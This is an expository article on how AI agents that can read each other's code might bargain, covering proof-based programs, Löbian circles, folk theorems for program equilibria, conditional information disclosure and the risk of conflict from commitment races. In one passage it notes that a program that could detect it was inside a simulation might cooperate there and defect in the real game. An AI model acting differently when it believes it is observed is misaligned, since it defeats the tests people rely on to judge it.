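Some evidence suggests that conditional treatment works well when others adapt. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In mixed populations of people and AI agents, an adaptive approach secured fair outcomes with substantially fewer AI agents than unconditional approaches needed, especially when selection was strong. The results favor strategic enforcement of fairness over simply setting a fair example. The model doesn't involve proofs about programs, so it supports only the general point that conditional treatment can influence others' behavior.

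### What exactly does Alice have to prove?

In DiGiovanni's wording, Alice looks for a proof that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands "if I stuck to them". This could mean a stand-in test, in which Alice checks whether Bob would accept getting nothing if he faced Hard, or a direct test, in which she checks whether he will accept getting nothing when he faces her actual program.

The stand-in test is simpler because Hard ignores Bob's program. This avoids circularity, so Alice can just run Bob's program with Hard's text as input. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does.

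But Bob's program can treat Hard and Prover differently. Suppose it settles for 0 against Hard and demands 50 from everyone else. It passes the stand-in test, so Alice demands 100. Bob's program then faces Prover and demands 50, and both agents end at −50. With the direct test, Alice would have found no proof and they would have split evenly. The stand-in test can also make Alice demand too little. If Bob's program resists Hard but would give way to Prover, she demands 50 when she could have had 100.

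Barasz and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Because JustBot never checks how an opponent will treat JustBot itself, an opponent can exploit it by cooperating with that exact FairBot and defecting against every other program.

Asking about a third program can still be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with a program that cooperates with them, so this alone doesn't show which of them would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot therefore needs its test against DefectBot, as well as its direct test, to tell the two apart.

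If her proof system is sound, a direct test also keeps Alice from demanding 100 from a program that will fight over it. But Bob's choice may depend on hers. Conceder settles for nothing only if Prover demands everything, and Prover demands everything only if it can prove that Conceder will settle for nothing.

Löb's theorem resolves this circle too. Let A be the statement that Prover demands 100, and B the statement that Conceder accepts 0. Prover's code guarantees □B → A, and Conceder's code guarantees A → B. Together these give □B → B, so B is provable. Prover finds the proof and takes all 100 units. Prover can therefore exploit Conceder by the same argument that lets two FairBots cooperate. If Prover's budget is too small to find the proof, they split evenly.

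Bob can't protect himself by requiring proof before he gives in. Suppose his program accepts nothing only if it can prove that Alice will demand 100, and otherwise demands 50. Let A be "Alice demands 100", B be "Bob accepts nothing", and □ mean "it is provable that". Then Bob's program gives □A → B and Alice's gives □B → A. Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a Löbian circle, and it makes both A and B provable. Alice therefore demands 100 and Bob accepts nothing, although she would have settled for 50 if he had been unwilling to yield.

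Alice could make her search easier by looking for a proof of A → B, "if I demand 100, Bob will accept". For Conceder, A → B follows directly from the code, without Löb's theorem. Acting on the proof is also safe, because once Alice finds it she demands 100, and if the proof system is sound, Bob accepts.

The drawback is that Bob will struggle to prove that Alice will be moderate. A proof that she will demand 50 would show that A is false, which makes A → B automatically true. If that proof were short enough for Alice to find and extend by a few lines, she would prove A → B and demand 100, contradicting the proof, so no proof that short can exist. A Bob who agrees to half only after proving that Alice will do the same might therefore end up fighting her.

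### Accepting an unfair demand only some of the time

Prover does worst against Hard, because its fallback is to fight. More generally, suppose Bob rigidly demands *d* units, where *d* is more than 50. If Alice yields, she gets 100 − *d*, and Bob profits from his demand. If she refuses, both get −50.

She can also accept only some of the time, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay on fairness suggested. If she accepts with probability *p* and otherwise fights, Bob expects *dp* − 50(1 − *p*), which equals (*d* + 50)*p* − 50. He does no better than with an even split if this is at most 50, so Alice needs

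*p* ≤ 100/(*d* + 50).

The table shows what happens when she accepts as often as this limit allows. Bob expects 50 in every row.

| Bob's demand | Highest *p* | Chance of a fight | Alice expects | Alice gets if she always yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.91 | 9% | 32 | 40 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 23% | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 33% | −17 | 0 |

The limit on Alice's probability of yielding to a demand of 100 is 2/3, because above that Bob does better by rigidly demanding everything than by taking a sure 50. She should stay slightly below the limit so that he does strictly better by asking for half.

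Mikhail Samin's essay *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues for this policy and takes the rule from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, in which children divide 12 sweets in an ultimatum game. A child who is offered 5 instead of 6 accepts with probability slightly below 6/7, so the other child expects slightly less than 6. Refusal leaves both children with nothing, so with 100 units to divide, the equivalent limit on the probability of accepting a demand of *d* would be 50/*d*. In the running example, Alice can accept more often because Bob also loses 50 in a fight. If he lost 200, she could accept a demand of 80 about 89% of the time.

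Alice therefore needs to know how bad a fight would be for Bob, though the limit doesn't depend on how bad it would be for her. Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in to threats at all.

This kind of deterrence can work without anyone randomising, as long as enough people reject low offers. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), proposers in ultimatum experiments usually offer 40–50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%. A proposer who tried to keep 85% would therefore succeed about half the time and average roughly 42%, less than an even split would give.

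*Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that random refusal gives a calculating opponent no more reason to raise an offer than a fixed threshold does, and that it encourages irrational optimists to take the risk. The payoffs support this. If Alice always refuses a demand of 80, Bob ends up 100 units worse off by making it than he would with an even split. If she accepts 77% of the time, which is the limit, he expects to do as well as with an even split. If he thinks she will accept 85% of the time instead, he expects about 60 and makes the demand. She could allow for his optimism by accepting only 60% of the time, but she would then expect −8 whenever he made the demand anyway.

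A further problem arises if Bob can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose he demands 100 units, which Alice accepts with probability 2/3, and then proposes an even split if she refuses. If she accepts the second offer, he expects about 83 units. Commenters on Samin's essay noticed this loophole. One suggested remedy is to always reject unfair offers until the other side makes its final offer, and to randomise only then. But Bob may have an honest reason for a new offer, such as having tried his alternative to a deal and found it worse than expected. Alice can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic, and she may lose a good deal if she refuses to reopen talks.

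Alice must also decide whether to revise her idea of fairness when she and Bob keep clashing. If she does, Bob can shift it by repeatedly demanding more. If she doesn't, two agents who sincerely disagree will go on fighting some of the time. One commenter thought that these fights would waste little in a simple division, but that with complex options they could waste almost as much as never giving in. Leaving some units unclaimed, as in Yudkowsky's earlier rule, would avoid the fights, but a rigid Bob won't accept less than he demands.

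### If Bob can't or won't adjust

The case for refusing depends on Bob taking Alice's policy into account. If he knows she will refuse 80, he does better by demanding 50. She then gets half and loses nothing by being willing to fight, because she never has to.

But Bob may have fixed his demand before he knew her policy. Refusing 80 then gives Alice −50 instead of the 20 she could have had, and it can no longer change what he asks for. Say that *a* is the probability that Bob adjusts, and that he demands 50 if he adjusts and Alice doesn't simply yield, but otherwise demands 80. Alice's three policies then have these values:

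- Always yielding gives her 20.
- Always refusing 80 gives her 50*a* − 50(1 − *a*), which is more than 20 only if *a* is above 70%.
- Accepting 80 just under 77% of the time gives her about 50*a* + 4(1 − *a*), which is more than 20 if *a* is above about 35%.

Random acceptance thus makes sense with half the confidence that outright refusal requires. Outright refusal punishes an unfair demand much more heavily, so it could still be better if it persuades many more Bobs to adjust.

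Some opponents clearly won't adjust. One commenter on Samin's essay gave the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, because the boulder's path doesn't depend on a prediction of what the driver will do. But if bargainers always yield to opponents that can't adjust, others have an incentive to appear unable to adjust. A bargainer could make itself unable to concede, or send a representative with no authority to change the terms, much as companies use customer service staff who can only say no.

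Defenders of the policy reply that Alice should consider why the demand exists. If someone made the boulder rigid because they expected drivers to swerve, she should treat it as a threat. If the boulder is natural, or if Bob would do the same whether or not anyone gave in, refusing has no deterrent value. A lender that repossesses a house after missed mortgage payments is protecting its own interests, so a borrower who dismisses its warnings as threats will lose the house. Alice can follow this advice only if she knows how Bob came to have his program, which the program's text may not reveal.

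Another commenter raised a deeper objection, that Bob can use the same argument as Alice. She wants to refuse whatever he does so that he will adapt to her, and he wants to demand 80 whatever she does for the same reason. The logic of incentives doesn't determine which of them should give way. The commenter saw possible reasons for the balance to favour the targets of threats, such as cooperation among them, but also for it to favour those who make threats.

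## Which divisions can conditional commitments sustain?

Folk theorems in game theory establish which outcomes can be equilibria when players make conditional commitments. For Alice and Bob, every division of the 100 units can be an equilibrium, so incentives alone don't determine which of them should give way.

### What each side can guarantee itself

The theorems depend on how severely one player can punish another. Suppose Alice wants Bob to do as badly as possible, while Bob knows her strategy and makes his best reply. Bob then gets his guaranteed payoff, which game theorists call his minimax payoff because Alice minimises the maximum he can achieve.

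In the running example, Alice's harshest strategy is to demand 100. Bob can then demand 0 and get 0, or demand more and get −50. Demanding 0 gets him 0 whatever Alice does, so his guaranteed payoff is 0, and so is hers. This relies on the rule that compatible demands never lead to a fight. If Alice could attack Bob even when he demanded 0, he could guarantee himself only −50.

A pair of payoffs is individually rational if it gives each player at least its guaranteed payoff. It is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it.

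### The punishment behind the theorem

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a pair of payoffs if and only if the pair is feasible and individually rational. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem with a narrow definition of "feasible", under which the players may randomise, but only independently of each other.

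No equilibrium can leave Bob with less than 0, because he could switch to a program that always demands 0.

The proof shows that every division has an equilibrium by extending the program that cooperates only with its own copy. For a 60–40 division, Alice and Bob both submit the same text: "If the other program is identical to this one, demand 60 when playing for Alice and 40 when playing for Bob. Otherwise, demand 100." The texts match, so the agents divide the units 60–40. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program demands 100 and he gets at most 0, so he loses at least 40 units by switching. Alice would likewise lose at least 60 if she switched.

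The same text works with 99 and 1 in place of 60 and 40, since Bob would still lose a unit by switching. At 100–0 he gets nothing either way, so he has no reason to switch. Every division from (100, 0) to (0, 100) is therefore a program equilibrium.

Conditional commitments can also sustain some wasteful outcomes. For example, the agents can each take 40 and leave 20 units unclaimed. Without programs, this wouldn't last, because Bob could raise his demand to 60 and get it. With the punishment in place, raising his demand would leave him with nothing. Yudkowsky's fairness rule needs a commitment of this kind.

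### Why a shared coin matters

Alice and Bob can reach any division of the 100 units without randomness. This changes if they can't split what they are contesting. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give this example, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob fights | Bob relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Alice relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

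Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, and fighting guarantees it a payoff of at least 2. If their programs randomise independently, the highest equal expected payoff is 3⅛ each, reached when each fights with probability 5/8. Both then fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time. If both programs had access to the same coin toss, they could use it to choose who fights and who relinquishes, which would raise each player's expected payoff to 5.

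Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem that includes these coordinated outcomes. It applies to commitment devices, a more general term for anything that selects a player's action based on the other player's device. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct one set of devices whose equilibria produce every individually rational pair of payoffs that the players could reach with shared randomness.

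The players don't need a trusted third party to toss the coin. Each submits a device with three parts:

- a target, which is an outcome or a lottery over outcomes
- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action.

If the targets match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part and use the result to draw an outcome from the lottery. For instance, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As long as Alice picks her number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whatever Bob picks, so he can't bias the draw. If the targets differ, both devices play their fallback actions, which serve as the punishment.

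The draw is fair only if Bob can't adapt his number to Alice's, so Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that react to her number. A program that reads all of the other program's text might react in this way. For a simple coin toss, they suggest a cryptographic solution in which each player submits a large number with either two or three prime factors. The outcome depends on whether both chose the same number of factors. If factoring is hard, neither player can tell how many factors the other chose until the other reveals them.

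These commitments are also voluntary. A player may opt out and play the original game, and the other side's device can't react to the action that player chooses.

### No division has priority

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorems make cooperation possible where both players would otherwise defect. They add less when Alice and Bob divide the 100 units, because every efficient division is already an equilibrium without programs. If Alice demands 60 and Bob demands 40, for example, neither gains by changing its demand. Conditional commitments preserve all these equilibria and don't favour any of them.

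A 99–1 division is an equilibrium, as an even one is, although Bob has less to lose by abandoning it. With a shared coin, the agents could also agree to split evenly on heads and fight on tails. This is an equilibrium too, because each agent expects a payoff of 0 and could not get more by switching programs.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with so many equilibria, the players need a great deal of coordination. They compare this to an estate agent's office stocked with contracts, where a sale goes ahead only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that people who can talk beforehand will probably agree on one, even if nothing they say is binding. But bargainers who prefer different contracts may each hold out for their own. Kalai and colleagues also mention the possibility of designing a narrower set of devices that would allow only efficient or "fair" outcomes, although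 someone would then have to decide what counts as fair.

### Other kinds of commitment

The answer changes if players can only restrict their own actions. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies players who first commit to a subset of their actions and then play the game that remains. "Never demand less than 50" is a commitment of this type, and a rigid demand is the special case in which only one action remains. Such commitments can help by ruling out threats, but Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, point out that they can't produce cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. However, Renou shows that they can lead to efficient outcomes when the players repeat the game a fixed number of times.

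Bastianello and Ismail instead let players condition on each other's actions. Alice's rule could be "demand 60 if Bob demands 40, and otherwise demand 100", with a matching rule for Bob. Both rules are satisfied if Alice demands 60 and Bob demands 40, or if both demand 100. If one pair of demands is better for everyone, Bastianello and Ismail select it. Otherwise, they treat the result as a disagreement and give every player the worst payoff in the game.

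With two players, this produces much the same folk theorem. An outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least what it could secure with a single fixed action, which is again 0 for Alice and Bob. With three players, at least one efficient equilibrium always exists. With four or more, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium, even if it gives someone less than they could have secured in the original game. The players can choose rules such that anyone who changes theirs causes a disagreement, so no player can gain by doing so. Bastianello and Ismail therefore also study a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their rules together.

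### When one side's strength is private

So far, each agent has known what every outcome is worth to both. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, considers players who make conditional commitments after learning something private, such as their own strength. The equilibrium payoffs are those that meet three conditions:

- They are feasible.
- They are interim individually rational. Whatever a player has privately learned, it expects at least as much as it would if the others punished it.
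- They are incentive compatible. No player would gain by acting as if its private information were different.

Incentive compatibility can conflict with efficiency, as a variant of the running example shows. Alice offers Bob a share of the 100 units, and they fight if he refuses. The winner takes all 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A strong Bob wins 70% of the time, so he expects 60 from a fight. A weak Bob wins 20% of the time and expects 10. Bob knows his strength, but Alice thinks he is equally likely to be strong or weak.

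If Alice offers 60, Bob accepts whether he is strong or weak, and she keeps 40. If she offers 10, a weak Bob accepts and leaves her with 90, but a strong Bob fights and she expects 20. The low offer is worth 55 to her on average, so she makes it. She would make it whenever she thought the chance that Bob is strong was below 5/7. If Bob is strong, they fight and waste 20 units.

A strong Bob could try to prove his strength by submitting to an inspection, but the inspection would also reveal a weak point. This example is adapted from one by DiGiovanni and Clifton, with different numbers. Suppose that if Alice attacked the weak point, she would gain 5 and Bob would lose 15. She won't attack without knowing where it is, because she would lose more from a misdirected attack than she would gain from a successful one. If Bob submits to an inspection, she will attack. The table shows their expected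 payoffs, with Alice's first.

| | Bob is strong | Bob is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob discloses nothing** | 20, 60 | 90, 10 |
| **Bob discloses unconditionally** | 45, 45 | 95, −5 |
| **Bob discloses on agreed terms** | 35, 65 | 85, 15 |

A strong Bob would rather fight than disclose unconditionally. In the last row, Bob's program allows the inspection only when Alice's program is committed not to exploit the weak point and to give him 65 if he proves strong or 15 if he proves weak. Bob then gains 5 units whether he is strong or weak, and Alice gets 60 on average instead of 55.

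Forges's theorem rules out these terms because they aren't incentive compatible. A weak Bob would gain 50 units by claiming to be strong. With conditional disclosure, Alice's program responds to what the inspection finds, so a false claim wouldn't help him.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove this in general in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. When players can verifiably disclose their private information under conditions they choose, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The third condition no longer applies, so efficient deals that depend on private information become possible.

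Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If Bob could prove his strength without exposing the weak point, a strong Bob would have no reason not to do so, and Alice could infer from silence that Bob was weak. Economists call this unraveling. In the 2022 version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents may often be unable to prove one fact without revealing others. If an agent has to share its source code or all of a neural network's parameters, it may expose something that others can exploit.

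### How the programs avoid waiting for each other

A rule such as "I disclose if you disclose" could leave both sides waiting for each other. Like Kalai and colleagues, DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this in their theorem by making each device condition on which devices the others have submitted. If every player submits the agreed device, the devices disclose to each other and carry out the deal. If one player submits a different device, the other devices punish that player and disclose nothing to it.

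Devices like these recognise only the agreed devices, so they are as brittle as the program that cooperates only with its copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that responds to what the other programs do. It builds on one that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the same move as that program.

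When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 program runs on average. With three players, each run would start two more, and the number of runs could grow without limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a shared random signal that makes programs at the same depth stop simulating together. The signal doesn't reveal the depth, because a program that could detect it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the actual game.

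Stopping at random leaves the programs slightly exploitable. If the highest possible payoff is 100, DiGiovanni and Clifton's bound implies that a player could gain at most about 2 units by switching programs when ε is 1%, and about 11 when ε is 5%. A smaller ε lowers this limit but makes the simulations run longer. Their proof guarantees an end only once the signal falls below ε at two consecutive depths, which takes about 10,000 levels on average if ε is 1%. The number of calls also grows exponentially with depth, so the program can't feasibly be run as written.

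Cooper and colleagues use shared randomness to extend Oesterheld's approach to games without private information. Their programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its guaranteed payoff. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Exactly which payoffs such programs can sustain is an open question.

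Alice may also be able to read Bob's private information directly from his code. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only what the programs decide. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's program had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

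### What the theorems assume

The theorems don't cover a race to commit first, because they assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously. If Alice could show Bob a binding demand for 100 before he chose his program, he could no longer deter her by threatening to punish it.

Each program must also be able to read the other and rely on the code it reads being the code that will run. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability their theorem requires. They add that separately trained neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

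The programs must also halt when they face each other. If they don't, Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined. For their more general results, they restrict which programs players may submit so that nobody can gain by deliberately failing to halt.

Finally, Alice can use an equilibrium to choose her program only if she knows which program Bob will submit. If she submits the program for a 60–40 division and he submits the program for an even one, both programs demand 100 and both agents end at −50.

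## Why can agents with conditional commitments still end in conflict?

If Alice and Bob each have to guess which program the other will submit, either can guess wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a small example to show that conditional commitments don't rule out the resulting conflict. Expecting the other side to make a conditional commitment can even cause it.

### A program that yields only to rigid demands

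In the Scheduling Game, Alice and Bob each let an AI assistant choose a meeting time. The meeting happens only if both assistants name the same one of three slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each of them. If the assistants name different slots, Alice and Bob both get 0.

Bob could submit a program, Opportunist, that names slot 1 if Alice's code is "always slot 1" and names slot 2 otherwise. This seems sensible, because Bob gets his favourite slot whenever Alice's program adapts to his, and he avoids a clash if her program always names slot 1.

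However, the exception gives Alice a reason to make a rigid demand. If she submits "always slot 1", Opportunist gives way and she gets 3, whereas any other program gets her at most 1. Suppose she thinks Bob will submit either Opportunist or "always slot 2". Agreeing to slot 2 guarantees her 1, so the rigid demand is better for her if the chance of Opportunist is above 1/3. Bob can reason the same way about Alice. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will submit Opportunist, both submit rigid demands and get 0.

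The table shows what happens when each of them chooses between these two programs, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob: always slot 2 | Bob: Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: always slot 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Alice: Opportunist** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two Opportunists also clash, because neither has the exact code that the other makes an exception for. The assistants agree only if one program is rigid and the other is Opportunist, and each person would rather submit the rigid one. Alice and Bob therefore have the same disagreement about programs that they had about slots.

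The same thing can happen with the 100 units. Opportunist accepts 0 against Hard, the rigid demand for 100, and demands 100 from every other program. If Bob will submit either Opportunist or Hard, Alice gets 0 by conceding, so Hard is better for her if the chance of Opportunist is above 1/3, as before. Her proof-based program does badly against both. Opportunist demands all 100 units from her program because it isn't Hard, and her program finds no proof that Bob would accept 0, so the two programs fight.

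DiGiovanni and colleagues describe such outcomes as subjective equilibria, in which each program maximises its owner's expected payoff given the owner's possibly mistaken beliefs about the other program. They acknowledge that this is a much weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. The Scheduling Game therefore shows that two agents can clash without either making a mistake in its reasoning, but not how often they will.

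### Looking before committing

DiGiovanni takes up the question again in his 2026 essay on equilibrium. He assumes, as in his bargaining model, that the agents have full credibility and no problems with private information, and asks why they wouldn't always make compatible demands. He considers three ways they might try to guarantee compatible demands.

Bob could look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, but this gives her a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni points out that she could monitor the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he uses it, so her program doesn't need to be able to tell whether he looked.

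Suppose Bob expects her to demand 80 if he looks. Looking then gets him 20 for certain. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her demand is compatible with his, and −50 if it isn't and they fight. He does better by not looking if he thinks the chance of a fight is below 30%. If a fight would instead leave him at −200, that chance would have to be below 12%.

Alice may not want Bob to commit before looking at her program, since they could end up in conflict. She could promise to make the same demand whether or not he looks, but this helps only if he learns of the promise and believes it before looking.

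*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a similar obstacle to Yudkowsky's fairness rule, under which agents who disagree about fairness settle for a somewhat wasteful deal. An AI called Friendly wants to use the rule with another called Clippy. Clippy refuses because it is confident that Friendly will back down without the rule, and it expects Friendly to demand more once the rule removes the danger of a destructive fight. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but to check that promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused the rule, which is harder to verify than most commitments. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is too confident, but says this would need a separate argument.

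### Backing down when demands clash

Bob could instead choose his program blindly but have it back down if its demand clashes with Alice's. This encourages her to demand more, as does the rule of withdrawing a demand after verifying an incompatible one. Suppose his program first demands 60, and she demands 90 from programs that back down. Bob then gets 10. With a rigid demand for 60, he would get 60 if she accepts 40 and −50 if they fight. He would therefore prefer the rigid demand unless he thought the chance of a fight was above about 45%.

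Bob could give his program a floor, so that it backs down to 50 but no further. This limits what Alice can gain by pressing him, but they will still fight if she has committed to 60. Renegotiation programs, which keep their default demands but accept an agreed improvement when the defaults clash, are less vulnerable to this problem. According to DiGiovanni, an opponent that raises its demand because Bob is willing to renegotiate disqualifies itself from the renegotiation.

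### Relying on similar reasoning

Alice and Bob might also make compatible demands without adapting to each other. Two copies of the same program with the same information will make the same choice, so each copy can treat its own choice as settling both. A decision theory is acausal if it takes such links into account even though neither choice causes the other. If Alice follows an acausal decision theory, she might commit to 50 because she expects Bob to reason as she does and commit to 50 too.

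DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice of program. Alice and Bob might model the problem differently, notice different evidence about other agents, or use different shortcuts for calculations too large to do exactly. Even with identical procedures, they might have different evidence when they commit.

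In a separate comment, DiGiovanni cites Sylvester Kollin's argument about functional decision theory, an acausal theory. The ideal version of the theory requires more computation than any real agent can do, so agents have to approximate it, and they are very unlikely to use the same approximations unless they are exact copies. Exact copies would also share values, so they would have little to bargain over.

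*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives two reasons to doubt that agents will converge on one way of reasoning about bargaining because it works better than all others. Agents may have to make high-stakes commitments before they are capable enough to find the best method, especially in a commitment race. How well a method works also depends on whom the agent meets, so an AI that has mostly dealt with opponents who yield may learn to bargain differently from one whose opponents fought back.

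Bob may also have a reason to deliberately make his reasoning independent of Alice's. If he can do so and is confident that she will concede, he gains by demanding more.

One reader objected that agents with causal decision theories could commit in advance to behave like acausal ones, that they would have to do so to remain competitive, and that the bargaining problem would disappear if they all did. DiGiovanni replied that what helps an agent compete is behaviour that leads others to treat it better once they observe it. If Alice expects to do better by demanding more, this gives her no reason to make a fair demand that Bob can't see before he commits.

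These objections show that similar reasoning can't guarantee compatible demands, but even a loose link between the agents' choices might prevent some conflicts. In the earlier game of Chicken, a hard agent demands 100 and a soft one asks for half but gives way if necessary. If Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is soft, she expects 55 from being hard and 35 from being soft. But if she believes their choices are linked, so that the chance of a soft Bob is 70% if she is soft and only 56% if she is hard, she expects 34 from being hard, which is less than the 35 from being soft. A difference of 14 percentage points is therefore enough to change her choice, though nobody knows whether the link between separately developed AIs would be that strong.

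### Would rational agents reach an equilibrium?

The two rigid demands in the Scheduling Game are not a Nash equilibrium, because either person could have got a payoff of 1 by giving way. If rational agents play Nash equilibria, they should therefore avoid this outcome.

DiGiovanni thinks this expects too much. AIs could choose from a wide range of conditional commitments, so each would be seriously uncertain about what the other will do. They may also have a reason to remain uncertain. If Bob learns enough about Alice's program to be sure of making a compatible demand, he may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for him. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for predicting Nash equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

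Other researchers have raised related doubts for decades. DiGiovanni quotes a 1984 paper by Pearce on the idea that a player can work out an opponent's choice by imagining being in the opponent's position. Pearce objected that this works only if the opponent has a single rational choice, which the argument assumes. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* describes a similar argument by Kadane and Larkey that players can use expected utility theory to choose what is best given the probabilities they assign to each other's moves, but no standard of rationality determines how they should arrive at those probabilities.

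A common extension, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, doesn't solve the problem. It allows Alice to be uncertain about private facts such as Bob's strength, but assumes she knows what he would do in each case. Here she is uncertain which program he has chosen.

DiGiovanni considers several arguments for expecting an equilibrium anyway, including that agents can learn from each other's past behaviour. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) formally supports this idea in repeated play.

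DiGiovanni replies that past encounters may not be enough for Alice to predict the one she now faces. Bob's earlier choices depended on what he then believed about his opponents, and those beliefs have probably changed. The stakes may also have been lower, or an authority may have kept order. Suppose Bob has given way in nine out of ten small disputes. He might give way in general, or only when little is at stake. Both explanations fit the record, but they lead to opposite predictions about a high-stakes dispute. Bob's past actions also reveal little about how his program would respond to a program it has never faced.

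Another argument is that rational agents can predict each other by introspection. Alice could ask which considerations seem important to her and assume that Bob will think of the same ones. DiGiovanni finds it implausible that all rational agents could predict each other this well. He thinks it more likely that agents fall into several clusters, each with its own way of reasoning and none clearly irrational, and that introspection works only within a cluster. If he is right, an AI might accurately predict agents in its own cluster but badly misjudge those outside it.

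The remaining argument is that real behaviour fits the equilibrium model. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from it, even in games with far fewer options than AIs with conditional commitments would have.

This is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but departures from equilibrium don't have to cause conflict. When people who could commit divided 12 euros, the standard prediction failed because they were more moderate than assumed, and they wasted little of the money.

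DiGiovanni suggests studying which beliefs AIs could plausibly have about each other and what each would choose given those beliefs. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world". Researchers could ask, for example, which demands stand out as natural points of agreement, or which beliefs training and competition tend to favour.

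He also warns against explaining Bob's behaviour with loose phrases such as "he doesn't want to be exploited" or "he reasons as if he moves first". The second phrase might wrongly suggest that Bob should ignore every offer from Alice, even one that would help them both, because responding would mean moving second. Bob has a reason to ignore information only if he expects that responding to it would leave him worse off. He might expect this of Alice's demands but not of every offer she makes.

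### Is conflict likely or only possible?

DiGiovanni's replies to these arguments show that learning, introspection and shared reasoning can each fail, but not how often they would, so they don't amount to a forecast of conflict. He explicitly rejects the claims that incompatible demands are inevitable and that risking a costly conflict is inevitable or rational. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak and overconfident.

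He also gave a reason to expect moderate demands. More kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so demanding too much is usually riskier, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical fairness. But AIs could have very different values, and some might think the risk of demanding more is worth taking.

Pessimism about what a moderate demand would achieve can make a rigid one look attractive to Alice. If a moderate demand would guarantee her an even split, the rigid one is worth the gamble only when the chance of Bob yielding is above 2/3. That threshold falls to 1/3 when she expects nothing from a moderate demand, as when Bob will submit either Opportunist or Hard.

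A few misjudgements can also cause many fights when agents commit blindly. Suppose nine agents in ten rigidly demand 50 and the tenth rigidly demands 60. If they meet in random pairs, 19% of the pairs fight, because a deal requires both agents to demand 50. The agents that demand 60 always get −50, so they would switch to 50 if they knew whom they were facing. Fights should become rarer if these agents can learn this from experience, but an agent that faces only one important encounter may find out too late.

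Greater intelligence would help agents find better ways to cooperate, but it doesn't obviously settle who gets what. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes problems posed by nature, which more capable agents can solve together, from bargaining problems, which agents pose for each other. As Alice gets better at predicting and influencing Bob, he may get better at doing the same to her. Similarly, improving a Go program makes it better at beating people, but not at beating a copy of itself.

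A reader commenting on the essay asked why people couldn't leave these problems to the AIs, which should be good at decision theory. DiGiovanni replied that AIs might face a commitment race early, before they have thought much about such races, and that skill at other kinds of problems may not carry over. The people who build the AIs might also make bad decisions about commitments and lock them in.

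### Does updateless reasoning help?

Some researchers hope that advanced AIs will avoid these problems by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, rather than observing what it can and then doing whatever looks best, as an ordinary agent does.

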